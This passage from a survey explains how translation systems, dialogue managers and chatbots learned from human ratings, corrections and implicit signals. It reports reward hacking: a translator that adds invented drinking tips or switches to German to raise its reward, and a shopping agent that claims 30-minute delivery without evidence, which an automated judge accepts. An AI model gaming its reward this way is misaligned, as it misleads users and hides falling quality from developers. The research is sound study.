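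It's also possible to collect ratings and then train on comparisons. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, paired up translations of the same sentence that people had rated differently, and trained a reward model with the following loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - (h_w - h_l)\right)$$

The human ratings of the better and worse translations are $h_w$ and $h_l$. Subtracting $h_w - h_l$ means that a pair with a large gap in ratings also needs a large gap in rewards. With the same underlying network as an established model that predicts ratings by regression, this method raised accuracy from 82.8% to 85.8% at ranking translation systems and from 54.5% to 55.4% at ranking individual translations. This contradicts the 2018 result about which loss works better, although people still gave ratings.

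Professional translators don't agree with each other much more than students did. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) asked groups of three to judge the same translations in three ways, two of which used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme for marking errors by type and severity.

| Task | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German |
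|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing between two translations was barely more reliable than assessing them separately, though it cost about a third less. Seeing both translations helped more when the translators also had to mark what was wrong. When two Chinese–English systems made the same mistake, translators marked it in both translations about 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% if they saw them together. Song and colleagues chose to compare systems of similar quality, so agreement would probably be higher for pairs with an obvious winner.

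### Learning from a log

The eBay ratings and the student ratings were both of translations that had already been produced, so the researchers had to use off-policy learning. Kreutzer and colleagues say companies are likely to work this way too, because updating a live system after each rating is risky. Some ratings are malicious or misleading, and the system may get worse before anyone notices. It is safer to log the ratings and test a new model before releasing it.

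The log reflects the old system's habits. If that system sometimes varies its translations, developers can correct for this by dividing by the probability $\mu$ that it would show each one:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of log entries and $r_i$ is the rating of translation $y_i$. A translation that the old system showed only 10% of the time counts ten times as much, which makes up for its rarity in the log.

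But a commercial system normally shows only its most probable translation, so $\mu$ is always 1 and the log contains no alternatives. Theoretical results suggest that learning from such a log is impossible in general. In translation it can still work to some extent, because the same words occur in many sentences and the model can use the ratings to learn where each word fits.

A small example shows two further traps in this formula. Suppose a log contains the translation "Light thunderstorm over the capital", with a poor rating of 0.25, and a perfect translation of another sentence, with a rating of 1. The new model gives each a probability of 0.3. With $\mu = 1$, the quantity to maximise is (0.25 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3)/2, or about 0.19. The easiest way to increase it is to raise both probabilities to 1, which gives 0.63. The model would then always forecast light thunderstorms, because even a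 poor rating adds to the quantity being maximised.

One remedy is to divide by the sum of the two probabilities instead of by the number of entries. The result is then 0.63 whether both probabilities are 0.3 or both are 1, so making everything in the log more likely no longer raises it. Lowering the probability of the "Light" translation to 0.1 raises the result to 0.81.

The other problem is that training on ratings between 0 and 1 never directly lowers the probability of a translation. Subtracting a baseline, here the average rating of 0.63, fixes this by making the poor rating negative. But the log still doesn't include a better translation to replace "Light thunderstorm".

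A reward model can fill that gap by scoring translations that aren't in the log, while the logged ratings correct its errors on those that are. In the eBay team's simulations, this method reached 31.1 BLEU from a fixed log, close to the 31.8 that the translation model reached when it received a new score for each translation it tried. The lack of exploration therefore lowered BLEU only slightly when the scores were reliable. When the scores came from shoppers, the reward model didn't help.

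Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to how they ask for feedback. They suggest signals that don't interrupt the user. For example, a translation could count as a success if someone copies or shares it unchanged, and as a failure if they correct it. Such signals are noisy too, and the eBay trial shows why it is worth checking them against shuffled feedback before relying on them.

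### Using old ratings to train a quality estimator

Eight hundred ratings is very little data, but organisers of translation competitions had been collecting human judgements for years. Researchers used those judgements to train quality-estimation models, which, like reward models, predict how people would rate a translation. They do this using only the source sentence and the translation, without a reference translation.

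In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality-estimation models to train two translators, one based on the language model Llama 2 and the other on the translation model NLLB. For each source sentence, the translator produced eight candidates and was trained by maximum likelihood on the one the quality estimator scored highest.

At first this often improved the translations, but in three of the four main settings the reward kept rising while the quality fell. One Chinese phrase shows what went wrong. The translator was supposed to write in English:

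| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
| The same line, followed by five invented tips for drinking safely | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" (German) | 4.58 |

Mistakes like these were rare at first, but once the quality estimator gave a few of them high scores, the translator trained on them and produced more. In the worst case, NLLB's score on BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4 for translation between Ukrainian, Czech and English. Its score on COMET, another learned metric, rose from 71.2 to 73.6, so a developer who looked only at COMET would have thought that training was going well. COMET is closely related to the quality estimator used as the reward, and He and colleagues suspect that both miss the same mistakes.

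With a hand-written rule that rejects any candidate in the wrong language or of an implausible length, BLEURT rose to 65.9 in the same setting instead of collapsing. Professional translators compared the Llama-based model's translations from before and after this training, and judged the new version better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These percentages include ties, so they show that training seldom made a translation worse, but not how often it made one better.

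The rule only catches mistakes that a program can easily detect. The translation "The patient must take the tablets" is in the right language and about the right length, so it would pass even if the original said "must not". If the quality estimator also missed the error, training could reinforce it.

### Assuming that human translations are better

In *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of collecting judgements by assuming that a good human translation is better than a machine's. They aligned English and Chinese editions of books paragraph by paragraph and added other human-translated texts. For each passage, they labelled the human translation as preferred and their own model's translation as rejected. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

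No one compared the two translations in each training pair, so the method uses human feedback only indirectly. Even so, people who compared the results tended to prefer the new model. In one direction between English and Chinese, they chose it over the old model by 38% to 32% on one test set and by 56% to 26% on another, with the rest tied. In one example, the old model translated "a piece of cake" as something like "as easy as eating cake", while the new one used a Chinese idiom for an easy task.

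The approach depends heavily on the base model and the texts. With a base model that had weaker Chinese, human evaluators preferred the version without reinforcement learning. The reward model's Chinese was apparently too weak for it to judge translation quality. A weaker model's translations should be easier to tell from human ones because its mistakes are more obvious, but a reward model can learn to recognise machine translation without learning what makes a translation good.

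For United Nations documents, Xu and colleagues could not assume that the human translations were better than the model's. An automatic metric scored the human translations higher only 50% of the time for French and 54% for Spanish, so they used the metric to relabel the pairs. After training, the new model scored higher on the metric than the old one in all five languages tested, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the old model higher for French.

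### Human judgements of stronger models

Labels from a metric are easy to produce, and much recent training for translation uses them. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compared such labels with human ratings. Annotators scored 200 pairs of English–Spanish translations without knowing which translation in each pair the metric had chosen. They preferred the metric's choice in 112 pairs and the rejected translation in 66, and scored the other 22 equally. The labels therefore contain useful information, but they disagreed with the annotators in about a third of the pairs.

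*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) warns that as translation models improve, real gains can get lost in the noise of human evaluation. As a remedy, it tests having an expert review and edit existing error marks, whether made by the same expert, someone else or a program.

Better models also make old feedback less useful. Amazon has many corrections that people made to translations by earlier systems, but its current model's translations are better than most of the corrected texts. The corrections still contain useful information, such as the conversational style that Amazon wants in Hindi. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach the model that style without making it copy everything else in the corrections.

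DPO doesn't suit this task, because it can lower its loss by making the corrected text more likely, even when the model could already do better. The new method starts from a different loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely the corrected and uncorrected texts have become since training began:

$$L = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose training raises $r_w$ to 1 and lowers $r_l$ to −1. The new loss is then 0.73 − 0.88 = −0.15. If $r_w$ instead falls to −1 and $r_l$ to −3, the new loss is lower, at −0.61. DPO would give both cases the same loss, because the gap between $r_w$ and $r_l$ is the same. The new loss therefore trains the model to make both old texts less likely, especially the uncorrected one. Another term stops the model's own original translation from becoming less likely, and a KL penalty at each token limits other changes.

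The researchers used another language model to judge whether each translation passed all seven of their quality checks. The new method raised the pass rate by 14.9 percentage points for English–Hindi and 4.6 points for English–Turkish, while DPO made no real difference for English–Hindi. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that all three parts of the method are necessary, but a version without the token-level penalty still raised the Hindi pass rate by 7.4 points.

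Professional translators then checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a similar improvement of 13.8 points. Fluency and style improved the most, but the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points, so the new model got the meaning wrong slightly more often.

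## How did task-oriented dialogue systems learn from their users?

A task-oriented dialogue system helps someone do a specific thing, such as finding a train, booking cinema tickets or choosing a restaurant. Many early systems worked by telephone. A speech recogniser turned the caller's words into text, and another program picked out details such as the departure city. A dialogue manager then chose the next act, such as asking for the date or confirming the city, and a template turned that act into a sentence. Researchers used reinforcement learning mainly to train the dialogue manager.

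A task-oriented dialogue system's goal looks much easier to write down than a translator's. A good call is short and gets the caller what they wanted. When callers ask about trains, for example, a program can count the turns, but it can check whether the system found the right train only if it has a record of which one the caller wanted.

### A bonus for success and a charge for every turn

The usual reward is a bonus for a successful call minus a small cost for each turn. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used

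$$R = 20 \times \text{success} - N$$

where success is 1 or 0 and $N$ is the number of turns. A successful call of six turns earns 14 points, a successful call of twelve turns earns 8, and a failed call of six turns earns −6.

These numbers determine how cautious the system should be. If asking "Did you say Torino?" adds one turn, the system should ask only if the question raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. With a bonus of 10, the threshold would be 10 points. Callers in a hurry might prefer a different balance from the one the designers chose.

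Researchers usually gave paid callers a task so that they could tell whether a call succeeded. In an example from Su and colleagues, the task is to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller gets the number, forgets to ask for the address and hangs up thinking the call succeeded, although it failed according to the task sheet.

Real callers have no task sheet to check the result against. If the system mishears "Torino" as "Trento" and reads out a train from Trento, it will still record the task as completed. It could ask callers whether they got what they wanted, but Su and colleagues say paid callers often answer inaccurately and real callers are often unwilling to stay on the line. Researchers can discard every call where the caller's answer disagrees with the task sheet, but this still requires a known task, and in the Cambridge experiments it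 took about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

### Fitting the reward to callers' ratings

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction to decide how much success and efficiency should count. PARADISE is a framework for evaluating dialogue systems. It describes a task as a list of values that the caller and the system must exchange, such as two cities and a departure time. It then measures success by the share of values that came through correctly, with a correction for chance:

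$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the share of correct values and $P(E)$ is the share expected from guessing. If a system gets 80% right and guessing would get 8%, $\kappa$ is 0.78.

The costs $c_i$ can be anything that designers want to keep low, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The performance of a system is a weighted sum:

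$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ converts each measure into the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that times in seconds and counts of utterances are comparable. Callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict their answers.

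Walker and her co-authors illustrate this with invented data on two train timetable systems, each with eight callers. System A asks callers to confirm what it heard, while system B mentions the cities as it asks its next question.

| Average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success ($\kappa$) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances spent on repairs | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

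The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops the total number of utterances, which mostly rises and falls with the number of repairs. System A's success is 0.24 standard deviations above average and its repairs are 0.69 above, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. System B scores higher, at 0.44, because these callers minded system A's extra repairs more than they valued its extra success. A designer who cared only about completing the task would have chosen system A.

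PARADISE is an early form of learned reward. People's ratings set the weights, and the formula can then predict satisfaction with new calls without further ratings. It is much cruder than a neural reward model, because designers choose the features and the regression only weighs them. It also needs $\kappa$, so someone still has to know what the caller wanted. Walker and colleagues note that $\kappa$ gives no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of a slow one, and they warn against assuming the weights will suit other tasks.

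Marilyn Walker later used a PARADISE formula as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) argues that no simple measure would work as a reward on its own. For example, making callers confirm everything annoys them and doesn't necessarily help them finish the task. ELVIS tried strategies at random in 219 calls with 73 people. The strategy it learned did significantly better than the random choices, although the test had only six callers and 18 calls.

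The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that experiments on ELVIS and two other systems showed that PARADISE could predict ratings but couldn't distinguish between different groups of users. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that by 2021 researchers mostly used PARADISE as a baseline for newer methods.

### Learning when to confirm

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a phone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey and learned its policy from a few hundred calls. The system needed to know the activity, the place and the time of day. It learned when to ask an open question ("How may I help you?"), when to ask for one specific detail, and when to confirm what it had just heard.

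The designers summarised each moment in a call with seven features, including which value the system was trying to get, the speech recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier. This gave 62 states. In 42 of them the system could choose between two acts, so there were $2^{42}$ possible policies, or more than four trillion.

First, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version that chose at random. A call earned +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the three values on the task sheet, and −1 otherwise. The researchers counted how often each act led from one state to another, then used these frequencies to calculate the value of each act:

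$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the act, $s'$ is a possible next state, and $R$ is the average immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends. Suppose the recogniser outputs "Lambertville" with low confidence. If confirming leads to a state worth 0.5 in 80% of calls and to one worth −0.2 in the rest, the value of confirming is 0.36. If continuing without confirming leads to a state worth 0.1, the system should confirm.

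The learned policy started with an open question and asked more specific ones if it had to try again. It asked users to confirm a value mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold depended on the value and on how the call had gone. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to test the policy.

| | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with all three values right | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
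| Score with partial credit, −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Caller's verdict, −1 (bad) to 1 (good) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Would use NJFun regularly, 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The improvement in completed tasks just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the improvement in the partial-credit measure passes it. Callers were no more satisfied than before, though with only 21 test callers, a modest change could easily have gone unnoticed. NJFun was trained on the task sheet alone, not on callers' judgments, so it is an example of training on a hand-written reward.

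The benefit also depended on the caller's experience. Completion rose from 46% to 69% in the last four of each caller's six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% in the first two, a drop that may be due to chance. Random choices are also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues used the training calls to estimate how five standard hand-designed policies would have performed. The learned policy seemed better than all of them, but its lead over a policy of asking open questions and always confirming was not significant.

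### Asking the caller only when unsure

Su's team wanted a reward that would work without a task sheet. Their system gave callers information about some 150 places to eat in Cambridge, and it learned to predict whether a call had succeeded while it was also learning how to conduct calls. After each call it went through these steps:

1. A neural network condensed the whole call into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained it in advance on 8,565 earlier calls, without using any ratings.
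2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn from few examples and estimates its own uncertainty, used those numbers to predict the probability that the call had succeeded.
3. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer provided the reward and became a new training example.
4. Otherwise the system treated its own prediction as the answer.

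The range was wider for the first 50 calls because the model had little data. The model also allowed for noise in the answers, so one careless "yes" had a limited effect.

In three runs totalling 2,550 calls, the system asked for feedback 454 times, 82% less often than if it had asked on every call. The table shows how often callers said they had found everything they were looking for. The researchers recruited these callers online and paid them.

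| How the system judged success in training | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's answer, if it matched the task sheet | 85.0% | – |
| Model trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | – |
| Caller's answer after every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Learned model, asking only when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three methods did not differ significantly up to call 500. After that, asking only when unsure did significantly better than asking every time, probably because the model smoothed out inconsistent answers. This is good evidence that a system can learn from far fewer verdicts without getting worse.

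However, the model was much better at recognising success than failure. Callers reported failure in 204 of the 2,096 calls where the system hadn't asked, and the model had spotted only 52% of these, so it rewarded about 98 failed calls as successes. A system that asks only when it is unsure won't get answers that correct its confident mistakes, so developers should also have it ask after a few randomly chosen calls. The system also optimised for callers' own impressions, and callers who forgot to ask for an address would still report success.

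### Corrections first, verdicts later

Feedback on a whole dialogue doesn't show where it went wrong. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) combined this kind of feedback with corrections. They first trained a neural network to book cinema tickets by imitating 100,000 example dialogues. The network had exposure bias because the examples rarely covered what to do after misunderstanding a customer.

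In the second stage, the system talked to users, and after each turn an expert corrected its record of what the user wanted, such as the film, the date or the number of tickets. Liu's team added the corrected dialogues to the examples and trained the network again. These dialogues covered the situations the system needed to learn about because its own mistakes had produced them. In the last stage, its only feedback was a reward of 15 points at the end for a successful booking and a penalty of one point per turn.

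The system got all the customer's details right 85% of the time on stored dialogues but only 51% of the time in live ones with new phrasings. Corrections to 500 dialogues raised the live figure to 67%. Reinforcement learning improved the system further, but when Liu's team tried it without any examples to imitate, the system still rarely succeeded after 10,000 dialogues. Reinforcement learning without corrections produced the shortest successful dialogues, but only because the system completed the easy bookings and failed the harder ones.

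Crowd workers then rated each of the system's turns from 1 to 5. The average was 3.99 after imitation, 4.38 after 1,000 corrected dialogues and 4.60 once reinforcement learning was added. These were the experiment's only human judgements of the system. Despite the paper's title, a program played the customer throughout training, and it could supply perfect corrections and verdicts because it had the details of the booking it was trying to make. Liu and colleagues therefore show that the combination works with reliable feedback, but not how well it would work with feedback from real customers.

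### Choosing acts without writing sentences

All these systems chose from a short list of acts. NJFun had at most two options at a time, and Su's restaurant system had 20. Liu's network chose acts such as "confirm the date", and templates supplied the words. Feedback could teach the systems when to confirm, but not how to explain a delay or calm an angry caller. If the designers hadn't included step-free access as an attribute of restaurants, training couldn't teach a system to answer questions about it.

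The short lists also made learning practical. NJFun needed only 311 calls because it had 84 combinations of state and act to compare, far fewer than the possible translations of a single sentence. Chatbots without a set task had neither this small set of choices nor a clear definition of success.

### Task agents in 2025 and 2026

Today's task agents use large language models, which write their own sentences and operate search tools and booking software. Researchers often train them with simulated users and automatic checks instead of real people's judgements. *MUA-RL* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has a language model play the user during reinforcement learning. *CM2* (2026) argues that a program often can't check realistic goals, and replaces a single test of success with a list of yes-or-no criteria for each turn.

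Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, found that carelessly designed rewards for individual turns lowered a customer-service agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, added a reward for the user's emotional state and reported improvements in both task success and users' emotional experience. But most evaluations still measure only whether the whole task succeeded, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

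Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a model on logs of real customers using a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They first rewarded the model for placing the product that the customer bought near the top of its ranking. They then used customers' follow-up messages, such as complaints and extra requirements. A copy of the model that could see the follow-up message calculated probabilities for each token of a new reply, and the model learned to match them without seeing the message. On logs kept back for testing, the model put the purchased product first 42% of the time, up from 27%. The share of replies that dealt with the customer's complaint or request rose from about 55% to 60%.

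The second figure is less convincing, because a language model judged the replies and no customer saw them. In one case, a shopper wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model suggested sets from two of the same brands and claimed they were available for 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the problem as solved, although the example contains no evidence that the claim was true.

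## How did open-ended chatbots learn from conversation?

People talk to open-ended chatbots about films, their families or nothing in particular, so developers can't judge a chatbot by whether it completed a set task. They can use the other person's reactions instead. Someone who enjoys a conversation may laugh, say thank you or keep typing, while someone who doesn't may write "What are you talking about?" Researchers have been trying to train chatbots on such reactions since about 2016, but a reply can please someone without being a good one.

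### A reward for good conversation, written by hand

Chatbots that learned to imitate film subtitles tended to be dull. "I don't know" is common in subtitles and fits almost any remark, so it is a safe prediction. Two copies of such a chatbot could also get stuck repeating "See you later" to each other. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote a three-part reward to discourage both behaviors.

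The first part rewards replies that are easy to answer. The researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary chatbot $p_0$ to calculate how likely each was to follow a reply $y$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|s|} \log p_0(s \mid y)$$

Here $S$ is the list and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in a dull response. The reward is higher when the dull responses are less likely.

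The second part rewards new information. A neural network turns the reply and the same speaker's previous turn into lists of numbers, $h_y$ and $h_{\text{prev}}$, and the program measures how similar they are:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{\text{prev}}, h_y)$$

If the speaker repeats the previous turn, the cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. A cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69.

The third part rewards coherence. If $x$ is the last two turns and $x'$ is the most recent of them, then

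$$r_3 = \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{|x'|} \log p_{\text{back}}(x' \mid y)$$

where $p_{\text{back}}$ is a model that works backwards, from a reply to the remark before it. "I don't know" scores badly on this last term because it could have followed almost anything. The total reward is $0.25 r_1 + 0.25 r_2 + 0.5 r_3$.

Two copies of the chatbot then talked to each other for up to five turns at a time, and a policy gradient trained them on the total. Judges compared the result with an earlier method that only discouraged generic replies:

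| What the judges compared | New chatbot better | Earlier method better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Whole conversations | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The conversations improved a lot, though the individual replies were hardly better. But the judges read conversations between two chatbots, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed talking to one.

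The rules also had gaps. In one conversation the chatbots asked each other's name and age over and over, because $r_2$ compares a turn only with the speaker's previous one. A longer memory would fix that, but the reward still wouldn't measure whether a reply is true, kind or useful. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward couldn't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

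### Learning from a teacher's replies

People often show by their replies whether a remark was right, though they don't normally score it. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, tested whether a model could learn from such replies alone, using simple questions with known answers. For example, the model reads that Mary travelled to the kitchen, and a teacher asks where Mary is. If the model answers "bedroom", the teacher may say "No, the answer is kitchen". For some correct answers, the teacher also gives a reward of 1.

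Weston compared three ways to learn from these exchanges:

- imitating every answer in the data, right or wrong;
- imitating only the answers that earned a reward;
- predicting what the teacher will say next, which Weston calls forward prediction.

Weston's design makes it harder for a model to learn to predict a teacher's response without also learning to answer the question. The network first estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct. It receives the learner's answer only after this step, and must use its estimates to predict the teacher's response. To predict whether the teacher will say "No" to an answer about where Mary is, the network has to estimate her location. After training, developers remove the part that predicts the response and use the estimates to answer questions.

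When the teacher gave only spoken feedback and no rewards, forward prediction reached 100% accuracy on questions about short stories. Imitating rewarded answers reached 20%, because there were no rewarded answers to imitate. Half the answers in the training data were correct. On harder questions about films, all three methods averaged 52% over ten kinds of feedback, while combining forward prediction with the imitation of rewarded answers reached 69%.

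A model can learn from "yes" and "no" without being told which is better, because only the right answer predicts which response will come. This works best when the wrong answers vary. In a version where half the mistakes were the same word, "bathroom", accuracy fell from 93% to 68%.

Weston's teacher was a script with six ways of saying yes and six of saying no, and the answers in the data didn't come from the model being trained. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let the model learn from responses to its own answers. A policy gradient did about as well as imitating rewarded answers, as we'd expect when every reward is 0 or 1. But the model trained by imitation could get stuck giving the same few answers unless it sometimes answered at random.

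They also tested whether the model has to update after every few questions. Online learning of this kind is awkward with real people, because each of them would have to wait for the latest version. It turned out that the size of the batch hardly mattered. The model could even answer a whole dataset of questions, train on all the feedback, and then start again:

| Accuracy after each round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
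|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewarded answers | 74% | 87% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Forward prediction | 99% | 96% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 29% |
| Both | 99% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 97% |

Forward prediction collapsed once the model got nearly everything right. The teacher then nearly always said yes, so the model could predict the teacher's response without considering the question. Its answers got worse, the teacher started saying no again, and the answers improved in the next round. Giving random answers half the time prevented the collapse, as did training equally on each type of response.

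Finally, the researchers replaced the script with crowd workers. They trained a model on 1,000 film questions with known answers, let it answer 10,000 more, and asked the workers to respond to its answers in their own words. One worker wrote, "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer", and suggested two better answers.

| Method | Accuracy with comments only | Accuracy with comments and a reward for every correct answer |
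|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewarded answers | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

The first figure, 33.3%, comes from the original 1,000 questions alone, since that method can't use comments. The comments therefore added almost ten percentage points, and rewards added only one more. This is good evidence that written comments are more useful for training than marks of right or wrong. But the workers could see the correct answer while they wrote, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer and might thank it for a wrong one.

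### Asking what it should have said

A chatbot can also ask for help. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let a model ask its teacher to rephrase a misspelt question, point out a relevant fact or supply a missing one. They found that asking improved the model's answers, though it was still being tested on questions with right answers.

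*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to small talk. Its chatbot chose replies from about 128,000 lines that people had written in earlier conversations. After each exchange, a classifier estimated how satisfied the person was. If they seemed satisfied, the chatbot carried on, and their message became a new example for it to imitate. If not, it wrote, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" It then learned to predict the person's suggestion.

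The classifier that detected dissatisfaction needed only 1,000 training examples. It used what the person wrote after the chatbot's reply, which is much more informative than the reply itself. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a method that relied on the chatbot's own uncertainty scored 0.56. Small talk often allows several good replies, so a chatbot can be unsure which to choose even when it isn't about to make a mistake.

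About half the suggestions could serve as replies word for word ("my favorite food is pizza"). Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!" The researchers trained the chatbot on all of them, unedited. They then measured how often it could pick out, from a list of 20 replies, the one a person had given.

| Training data | Starting with 20,000 human examples | Starting with 131,000 |
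|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied people | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Plus 60,000 suggestions | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| Plus about 32,000 of the chatbot's own approved replies | 22.7% | 40.4% |

Suggestions helped more than messages from satisfied users, probably because each suggestion addressed a mistake the chatbot had just made. The gains were much smaller when the chatbot already had plenty of human conversations to learn from.

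In the last row, the researchers trained the chatbot to repeat its own replies when the classifier labelled them as satisfying, and it got much worse. This may be partly because they had trained the classifier to separate replies rated 1 out of 5 from those rated 3 or more, so "satisfied" included people who found a reply only acceptable. The test also favours human habits, since the chatbot has to pick the reply a person gave. Even so, the drop suggests that a lack of complaints is a poor reason to imitate a reply, though it is more useful for deciding when to ask a question.

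### Asking people outside the conversation

Feedback can also come from people who aren't part of the conversation. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) used conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon's customers talked to chatbots built by university teams. Customers rated each conversation as a whole from 1 to 5. To get feedback on individual replies, the researchers asked crowd workers to read more than 15,000 conversations and answer yes or no to whether each reply was comprehensible, whether it was on topic, whether it was interesting, and whether they wanted to continue the conversation.

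The workers found 80% of the replies comprehensible but only 16% interesting. A neural network trained to predict their answers was right about whether a reply was interesting 83% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answered no, which would have been right 84% of the time. The network's four predictions correlated weakly with a separate set of human ratings, with coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4.

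The team generated 15 candidate replies and used the predicted scores to pick the best. They also added the scores to the training loss. Normally a program can't differentiate through a choice of words, so they gave the evaluator a blend of all the words the chatbot might choose, weighted by their probabilities. This blend changes smoothly with the chatbot's parameters, so the team could train the chatbot on the evaluator's score without reinforcement learning.

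| Chatbot | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Engagement, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| Predicted scores in the loss | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| Best of 15 candidates | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among candidate replies. The program that chose had learned to use the four scores to find the reply with the highest BLEU, measured against the original chatbot's reply, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the workers' opinions and how much from copying the earlier chatbots. All four versions also scored well below the middle of the scale.

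### Counting laughter and thanks

Labelling every reply is expensive, and people rarely press a feedback button. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried to infer approval from ordinary messages instead. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website, collected 14,232 exchanges with people over several months, and decided only afterwards which reactions to reward. The table shows the signals they combined and the average quality rating, out of 7, for a chatbot trained on each signal alone.

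| Signal | How the program measured it | Weight in the combined reward | Quality when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Which emojis a model trained on tweets would expect with the person's message | 0.14 | 2.47 |
| Questions | Half a point if the chatbot used a question word, half for a question mark | 0.16 | 2.29 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| Words elicited | Length of the person's response | 0.15 | 2.11 |
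| Improving sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.14 | 2.02 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurred in the response | 0.15 | 1.96 |
| Similarity | How close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the person's message | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| Up and down votes | Clicks on arrows beside a reply | Not included | 2.14 |

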